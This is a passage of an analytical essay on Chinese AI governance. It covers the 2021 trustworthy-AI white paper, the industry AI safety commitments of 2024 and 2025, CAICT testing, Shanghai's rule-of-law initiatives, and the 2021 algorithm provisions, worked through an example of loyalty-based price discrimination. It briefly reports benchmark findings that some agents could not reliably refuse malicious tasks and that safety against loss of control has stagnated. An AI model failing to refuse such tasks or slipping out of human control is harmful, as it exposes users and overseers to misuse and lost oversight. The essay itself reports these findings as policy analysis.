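Sheehan argued that the white paper largely follows international definitions. He wrote that its framework almost exactly matches one the consulting firm Deloitte had published the year before and aligns closely with the OECD's. He also pointed to its long section on foreign work, including White House orders, European rules, and projects at IBM and the Linux Foundation. He took the similarity as evidence that debates abroad influence Chinese policy, even when direct American criticism does not.

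The preface supports much of this. It cites the G20's 2019 principles and credits the European Union and the United States with putting trust at the centre of their AI governance. But it quotes Xi Jinping first. In October 2018 he told the Politburo to guard against AI's risks to protect the people's interests and national security, and he wanted AI to be secure, reliable and controllable. The white paper's first characteristic, "reliable and controllable", repeats two of those words, so Xi is a closer source for this part of the list than Deloitte.

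It is also unclear who would control "controllable" AI. To an engineer, the word suggests that an operator can stop a faulty machine. According to He, Da Hongfei, who runs the Shanghai blockchain company Onchain, said at the conference that he wanted "manageable" blockchains, which people could review and edit to screen out "socially harmful information" and block illegal transactions. Da was not discussing AI, but a Chinese executive or official could easily mean this kind of control by "controllable" AI.

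None of the five characteristics mentions human rights or limits what a government may do with the technology, whereas the OECD's principles include human rights and democratic values. A government could run a camera network that recognises every ethnic group equally well, explains its matches, protects its data and has an officer responsible for errors, and still use it to follow people who have done nothing wrong. Sheehan recognised this problem, and thought foreign influence was unlikely to curb many of the worst human rights abuses involving AI. His comparison holds for the engineering, although a consultancy's checklist for companies was always likely to resemble another such checklist. It is much weaker evidence of whether China and the West agree on the proper uses of AI.

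Sheehan was most hopeful about testing. CAICT had opened a "Trustworthy AI Evaluation" programme in April 2021 and invited companies to submit products. He compared such tests with ImageNet, a contest that spurred progress in image recognition by measuring it, though he expected the early versions to be crude. The comparison works better for robustness than for fairness, because ImageNet depended on people agreeing about what a photograph shows, and they agree less about what is fair.

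### What companies said in July 2021

Tao Dacheng, the director of JD Explore Academy, one of the bodies behind the white paper, acknowledged that much remained to be done. According to He's report, Tao said the "first and foremost task" was to find ways to quantify stability, explainability, privacy protection and fairness. Without such measures, nobody could yet certify a product against the white paper's framework with much confidence. Tao added that JD would use its retail, logistics, health and technology businesses to achieve breakthroughs and contribute to basic research, but He's report gives no date or amount by which anyone could judge that promise.

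Ant Group, which runs the payment service Alipay, said it was already training AI to imitate hackers' attacks so that it could find weaknesses and strengthen its defences. Its chief AI scientist, Qi Yuan, said the technology was helping to stop fraud and protect transactions on Alipay. That work is useful if the claim is true, but the claim did not commit Ant to anything new. Ant took the idea further at a later WAIC by launching an AI security testing platform, according to Help Net Security's *Ant Group supports industrial collaborations in the digital economy*.

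In his keynote, Zhou Hongyi mainly gave advice to others, calling for security to be a basic city service. He also wanted cities to combine offensive and defensive capabilities, according to China Daily's *Quotable quotes at World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2021). The article includes no promise by 360 itself.

SenseTime came closest to a statement of principle. Its chief executive, Xu Li, spoke of a "development-oriented" ethics that balances several objectives to make AI sustainable, human-centric and controllable. This promise is hard to test, because a company can always claim to have balanced its objectives. In the same press release, SenseTime introduced SenseCore, its new computing infrastructure, and announced an entertainment venture based on the science-fiction novel *The Three-Body Problem*.

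The organisers' list of outcomes includes no joint pledge by companies, and there is no known report of one from that July. The industry alliance AIIA already had one, the Industry Self-Discipline Joint Pledge, which came out of working groups that CAICT officials led in 2019 and 2020. Singer (2025) writes in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that this work laid the foundation for later Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

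### The commitments of 2024 and 2025

Seventeen companies made more definite promises in December 2024 by signing the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). The signatories included Ant, 360, SenseTime and Tencent, but not JD, whose laboratory had helped write the white paper.

Signatories promise to name a person responsible for AI safety, set up a specialist team, and manage risk from development through to deployment. They must have experts attack each model, a practice called red-teaming, before releasing or updating it. They also promise to detect poisoned training data, encrypt the data that users supply, run regular penetration tests on their infrastructure, and tell the public about their models' abilities, limits and risks. The last of the six commitments is to research newer dangers. Several of these commitments, such as having a safety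 team, are much easier to check than anything companies said in 2021.

The text is weakest on how much risk a company may accept. Each signatory defines its own "realistic safety risk baselines", and none is required to withhold a model that does badly. Singer compared the text with the commitments that mostly Western companies had made in Seoul that May, and found the wording so close in places that the Seoul commitments had probably inspired it. But the Seoul text focuses on red lines and what a company will do if a model crosses them, while the Chinese text covers data, infrastructure and open-source models more fully. Singer's explanation is that Beijing wanted AI to boost the economy and that red lines might have looked like overregulation.

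At WAIC on 26 July 2025, CAICT led the release of a revised text, CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). CnAISDA is a network of Chinese institutions that acts as the country's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. The revision changed "safety" in the English title to "security and safety", although the Chinese word is *anquan* in both versions. A seventh commitment covers international cooperation, including sharing methods for assessing risk.

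The sixth commitment changed in substance as well as title. Concordia AI saw slightly more focus on frontier safety, but noticed that the mentions of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) and of AI in robots were gone. The new version also drops a 2024 phrase that asked companies to look for "uncontrollable elements" in such systems. Companies are now asked to assess how people might abuse AI in high-risk situations. This is a worthwhile request, but it moves attention away from what a system might do by itself.

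Both texts place signatories under the oversight of "all stakeholders" without naming a responsible body. In practice the job falls to CAICT, which said in 2025 that it would put the framework into effect through disclosure and testing. CAICT also co-wrote the white paper and runs AIIA's secretariat, so it is checking promises that it helped draft and that it wants companies to keep signing. By the 2025 conference it had published summaries of 43 common practices, which Concordia AI found "relatively generic", with little detail about any one company.

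Sources differ on who signed the second round. Concordia AI counted five newcomers, including the phone maker Honor and the telecoms company ZTE, on top of the original 17. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported that DeepSeek, one of the 17, was missing from the second round. CAICT's website may have carried over the earlier names. According to the same article, no Chinese company that had signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and compliance elsewhere was patchy.

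### Evidence from 2026

In February 2026, 13 Chinese companies signed a separate set of AIIA commitments on agent safety, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. That month CAICT also widened its safety benchmark to cover deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse. In its first results of the year, agents running on users' own devices seldom produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. The tests announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the newly added risks.

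CAICT has usually published these results without the companies' names, so readers cannot tell which scores belong to signatories or whether signatories' products were any safer than other companies'. China Daily reported that the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a large group of experts, drew attention to the 17 companies' commitments, but that does not prove that any of the companies have kept them.

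Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in autumn 2026 on a new safety department at ByteDance, whose cloud business signed in 2024, and on the staged release of GLM-5.3, a model from Zhipu, another signatory. Both steps fit the commitments, though the companies may have had other reasons for taking them. But Concordia AI's own monitoring found in May that safeguards against misuse were improving across frontier models while safety against loss of control stagnated, and in August that several models had crossed a key risk threshold.

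Western companies have not solved the problem of checking promises either. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credited Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with fuller safety frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, but found that the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and a clear statement of who makes decisions.

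## The rule of law: from legal forums to binding rules

Only a legislature or regulator could require algorithms to be fair in the way CAICT and JD described. Lawyers at the Shanghai conferences had been discussing such rules since 2018 under the name *fazhi* (法治), which their English publications translate as "rule of law". English-speaking lawyers usually take that phrase to mean that the law also binds the government and that independent courts can enforce it. At the forums, it mostly meant writing laws to govern AI and using AI to run the legal system. According to Cui's summary, the Communist Party's plan for a law-based China, issued in early 2021, called for both prompt work on AI legislation and the use of AI to build a "smart rule of law".

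Lawyers released their own Shanghai initiative, on AI and the future rule of law (人工智能与未来法治构建上海倡议), on 19 September 2018, a day after the one on safe development. More than 250 people attended the seminar where it was released, according to Wang Jiayi's report in Wenhui Bao. Experts there wanted laws, ethical norms and the ability to assess and control AI's risks, and they also expected AI to help build the rule of law. Cui counts 14 proposals in four areas: basic concepts, legal means of promoting and safeguarding AI, teaching and research in AI law, and international cooperation.

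Cui Yadong, who headed the Shanghai Law Society, had earlier been president of Shanghai's High People's Court. In *"Artificial Intelligence" Makes Judicature More Just, Efficient and Authoritative*, written during that presidency, Cui (2017) described the city's judges as moving from "Internet+" to "AI+". By 2021, according to Cui's later yearbook, software was giving people who handle criminal cases standards for collecting evidence, to reduce arbitrary decisions. Tax officials in Zhejiang province were using data analysis to catch live-streaming sellers who evaded tax.

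A program can stop an officer from sending a case to court with a required document missing. It is much less useful for deciding whether a witness is lying. A defendant may also have trouble challenging a recommendation that even the judge cannot explain. Cui's overview presents these systems as progress but gives no error rates.

### The Blue Book

The Law Society compiles its yearbook, the *Blue Book on AI and the Rule of Law in the World*, with two Shanghai law universities and a Tsinghua research institute in Zhejiang. Cui proposed it in early 2019. Its academic advisers are the jurist Zhang Wenxian and Tsinghua's Xue Lan. The city government listed the yearbook among seven actions in its 2019 plan to make Shanghai a centre of AI.

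The third edition appeared at the 2021 conference, in the year of the Party's centenary. The English version, Cui's *Blue Book on AI and Rule of Law in the World (2021)* (2024), covers policy, law, research and practical applications in China and abroad in 458 pages. It counts more than 520,000 AI patent applications worldwide over ten years, about three-quarters of them Chinese. On liability, the editors argue that people who use today's "weak" AI as an aid should bear the risk, because the software does not make fully independent decisions. They also discuss court cases, including one in which judges ordered a Hangzhou wildlife park to delete a visitor's facial data, which it had collected without needing them. In April 2021, an appeal court ordered the park to delete his fingerprints too.

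The yearbook also has an index that scores the development of AI law, which its editors call the first in the world. The index relies partly on a questionnaire, and only 2.12 percent of respondents for the 2021 edition were over 60, although elderly people were among the intended users of the city's AI services. The yearbook is more useful as a collection of documents than as an assessment of Chinese policy. Its preface names Xi Jinping Thought on the Rule of Law as its guide, and the next edition attributes a fall in AI court cases partly to the success of new regulations, although the pandemic had reduced court cases of every kind. That edition also misdates two major laws.

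### The data agreement and the experiment

The organisers of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference mention the Baiyulan open data agreement (白玉兰开放数据协议) in one line of their list of outcomes, without giving its terms or saying who drafted it. The agreement is named after the white magnolia, Shanghai's city flower. Such agreements generally set out whether someone who downloads a data set may copy it, change it, or train a commercial product on it, so companies do not have to negotiate each exchange separately. But the owner of a data set cannot sign away the rights of the people whose details are in it, so privacy law is still needed alongside an open licence.

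Shanghai's ten-year field experiment was instead meant to derive rules from practice. Its director, Wang Youqiang, hoped that it would help officials design management systems and teach users to protect themselves, and that other regions might adopt the results, according to China Daily. Shanghai Daily reported that the plan also proposed a system for spotting the risks of digitisation early. The experiment resembled a national programme of social experiments with AI, whose fields included education, health, elderly care and city management, according to IGF's *Explore the Road of Intelligent Social Governance in Advance* (2022), a session description for a United Nations internet forum.

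A controlled experiment on whether facial recognition makes housing estates safer would compare estates that have it with similar ones that don't, ideally with the estates that get it chosen at random. The newspaper accounts mention monitoring and public concerns but no comparison groups. Without them, the centre could still learn what people complain about, but it would struggle to show what effects the technology had.

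In July 2021, the Supreme People's Court published rules on facial recognition that required consent and forbade companies to coerce it, according to *2021 网络安全的上半场* (2021), a magazine from the security company Qi An Xin (奇安信). The experiment included facial recognition among its first four subjects, but its first findings were not due until 2024.

### Was this agile governance?

At the conference, Xue Lan contrasted agile governance with two earlier approaches, a "responsive" one that waits for problems and a "concentrated" one that tackles them together. Xue told He that developing the technology and its rules at the same time might be the sector's biggest challenge. In an interview with Tsinghua University that autumn, Xue argued for agile governance on practical grounds, saying that small problems left unaddressed can pile up until society turns against a technology altogether.

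The months around the conference produced a good deal to test this against.

| Document | Passed or published | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Data Security Law | Passed 10 June 2021 | 1 September 2021 |
| Revised cybersecurity review measures | Draft 10 July 2021 | 15 February 2022 |
| Personal Information Protection Law | Passed 20 August 2021 | 1 November 2021 |
| Algorithm provisions | Draft 27 August 2021 | 1 March 2022 |
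| Ethical norms for AI | 25 September 2021 | Same day, not binding |

The Data Security Law makes organisations responsible for protecting the data they handle and provides for security reviews and export controls. The Personal Information Protection Law covers information about individuals. Neither law was especially agile, since legislators had worked on both for years and the texts state broad duties that are meant to last.

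The cybersecurity review draft was closer to Xue's first approach. The internet regulator had started investigating the ride-hailing company Didi on 2 July, two days after its shares began trading in New York. The draft came out on 10 July, the last day of the conference. It would extend security reviews from operators of critical infrastructure to companies that process data, and require any company with personal information on more than a million users to undergo a review before listing abroad.

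China also used concentrated governance. 奇安信 describes a campaign, begun in May, against spying through home cameras. Officials summoned 14 makers of surveillance apps, inspected 18 cloud platforms and found more than 40,000 weaknesses in networked cameras. Xue's approaches are therefore better understood as methods China was using at the same time than as successive stages.

The algorithm provisions fit the idea of agile governance best. They deal with one family of technology, and regulators took about six months to get from the public draft to rules in force. But agile governance also requires someone to check how the rules work and change them.

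Article 5 of the national committee's ethical norms, *新一代人工智能伦理规范* (2021), calls for agile governance, and the last article provides for revision as AI develops. The committee, chaired by Xue, set out six basic requirements and 18 specific ones for officials, developers, suppliers and users, but no penalties for ignoring them. People must be able to leave an interaction with AI, or halt the system, at any time, and AI must always remain under human control. Under Article 7, officials must not misuse their power over AI in ways that harm people's lawful rights, which is nearer to the English sense of "rule of law" than most of what the forums discussed.

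On one point, binding law came before non-binding principles. The Personal Information Protection Law, passed five weeks before the norms, already required companies to offer an alternative to personalised marketing or an easy way to refuse it. Under Article 16 of the norms, suppliers should provide a simple way to opt out of AI.

### How the algorithm provisions work

The internet regulator issued the provisions jointly with the government bodies responsible for industry, policing and market supervision. They cover programs that recommend, rank, filter or generate content, such as those behind video feeds, and programs that assign work, such as those that send couriers to restaurants.

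A provider whose service can shape public opinion or mobilise people must file details with the regulator within ten working days of launching it. The filing includes the type of algorithm, its field of use and a self-assessment by the company. This is registration rather than licensing, since the service may already be running. Officials learn from the filings which algorithms exist and whom to ask about them. Providers must also keep logs and give inspectors technical help, which partly meets the Shanghai initiative's call for "transparent supervision".

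Users must be able to choose results that do not depend on their personal characteristics, or to switch off recommendations easily. They can also delete the labels that a company has attached to them, such as "new parent" or "likes horror films". The right is to avoid personalisation, so someone who switches off a personalised news feed may still get a feed ranked by popularity or date.

Companies may not use algorithms to impose unreasonable differences in price or other terms based on consumers' preferences or buying habits.

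The provisions require platforms that manage work by algorithm to protect workers' pay, rest and holidays, and to improve how they distribute orders and set hours, rewards and penalties. For example, if a delivery app bases its deadlines on the fastest recent trips, couriers hurry to meet them, and their faster trips make the next deadlines tighter. A platform could avoid this by using typical times and allowing extra time for bad weather. The provisions leave the method to the company, so inspectors have no fixed delivery time to check against.

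They also require providers to promote "mainstream values" and "positive energy", common terms for content the Party approves of. The filing system helps regulators both investigate unfair prices and control what people read.

### A travel app that charges regulars more

Chinese consumers call it *shashu* (杀熟), roughly "fleecing the regulars". A reporter at the 2018 safety forum had already asked in Wenhui Bao who could be sure that internet giants would not use people's private data this way.

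A travel app might sell a hotel room for 500 yuan. Of every 100 regular customers who look at it, 90 book. At 560 yuan, 85 would still book, because regulars seldom compare prices elsewhere, and sales to them would rise from 45,000 yuan to 47,600. New customers are warier. Of every 100, 60 book at 500 yuan but only 45 would at 560, so the higher price would cut sales to them from 30,000 yuan to 25,200. The app therefore makes the most money by charging regulars 560 yuan and new customers 500. A program can arrive at these prices by predicting who will book at each price, without being instructed to charge regulars more.

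According to He, the backers of the Shanghai initiative pledged "algorithm fairness". But if a customer called this unfair and the company disagreed, nobody was responsible under the initiative for settling the dispute.

The white paper would at least encourage the company to measure the problem. Digital Policy Alert's *Published White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in a database of digital rules, classes it under design and testing standards. A tester could request the same room at the same moment from a regular customer's account and a new one, and repeat this many times because hotel prices also change with demand. But fairness tests often compare men with women, or one region with another. The app could pass these tests and still overcharge regular customers if nobody tested for loyalty.

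The algorithm provisions address the practice directly, though much depends on the word "unreasonable". The company could set the official price at 560 yuan and send each newcomer a 60-yuan voucher, and customers would pay exactly what they paid before. China's February 2021 antitrust guidelines for platforms accept offers to new users for a reasonable period as a possible justification for different prices, and most shoppers would probably accept them too. An open, one-off voucher seems much easier to defend than a hidden surcharge that a regular customer pays for years, but many cases fall in between.

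The provisions rely partly on other laws for enforcement. They set their own fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for failings such as not filing or not offering the off switch, but these apply only when no other law sets a penalty and either the company refuses to correct the problem or the breach is serious. For unfair prices and the treatment of workers, they refer regulators to other laws. The most useful is the Personal Information Protection Law, which separately bans unreasonable price differences in automated decisions and allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of a year's turnover in serious cases.

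| Text | What it asks of the app | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai initiative | Fair algorithms, with fairness undefined in published accounts | Nobody |
| White paper | Measurement and reduction of bias | Nobody, though CAICT can test products that companies submit |
| Algorithm provisions | No unreasonable price differences based on preferences or habits | Regulators, with penalties from other laws |
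| Personal Information Protection Law | Transparent automated decisions and no unreasonable price differences | Regulators, and courts when someone sues |

A customer has to discover the surcharge before she can sue, which is difficult because few people see what a stranger paid, and her loss is only 60 yuan. Regulators can demand the company's records and compare thousands of bookings, so enforcement probably depends far more on them than on individual lawsuits. The off switch may not help the customer much either, because it changes which hotels she sees, and a company might argue that pricing is a separate system.

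### Did the conference influence the rules?

The 2021 conference came too late to influence some of this legislation. Legislators passed the Data Security Law four weeks before it opened, and had published a first draft of the personal information law in October 2020. The idea of letting users turn off personalisation predates the first WAIC and both Shanghai initiatives. China's E-Commerce Law, passed in August 2018, required online sellers who personalise search results to offer an alternative that ignores personal characteristics.

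The draft algorithm provisions appeared seven weeks after the 2021 conference, so the conference could have influenced them. The timing could also be a coincidence, since the Party had called for AI legislation in its plan at the start of the year. The citations suggest other sources. The provisions cite the cybersecurity, data security and personal information laws as their basis, and the ethical norms cite the 2017 national AI plan and the 2019 national principles. This is fairly weak evidence against the conference's influence, because Chinese rules normally cite higher-ranking documents and would be unlikely to mention a trade fair even if an official had picked up an idea there.

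A better clue to influence is that Xue Lan advised the Blue Book, spoke at the conference and chaired the committee that wrote the ethical norms, so he could easily have carried ideas between the three. But he already chaired the committee before 2021, so he may have brought its ideas to Shanghai rather than the other way round. The most specific claim of influence on the binding provisions is Singer's, that the industry alliance's earlier work on a self-discipline pledge laid their foundation. That influence would have come through CAICT and would not have required the conference.

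The case for influence is stronger within the city. In his opening speech in 2021, Li Qiang promised "safer agile governance", and Article 4 of Shanghai's 2022 regulation on the AI industry uses nearly the same words, setting the goal of an industry with agile and safe governance. Agile governance was already one of the eight national principles of 2019, but its pairing with *anquan* (safety) suggests that the speech and the regulation came from the same city policy. By contrast, Shanghai's data regulation of November 2021 cites the two new national data laws as its basis.

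Regulators have since added to the algorithm provisions instead of replacing them with one general law. Rules on deepfakes took effect in January 2023 and rules on public generative AI services that August, both using the same filing system. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, put an article on AI into national legislation. The article supports research and computing infrastructure and calls for ethical norms and closer monitoring of risks.
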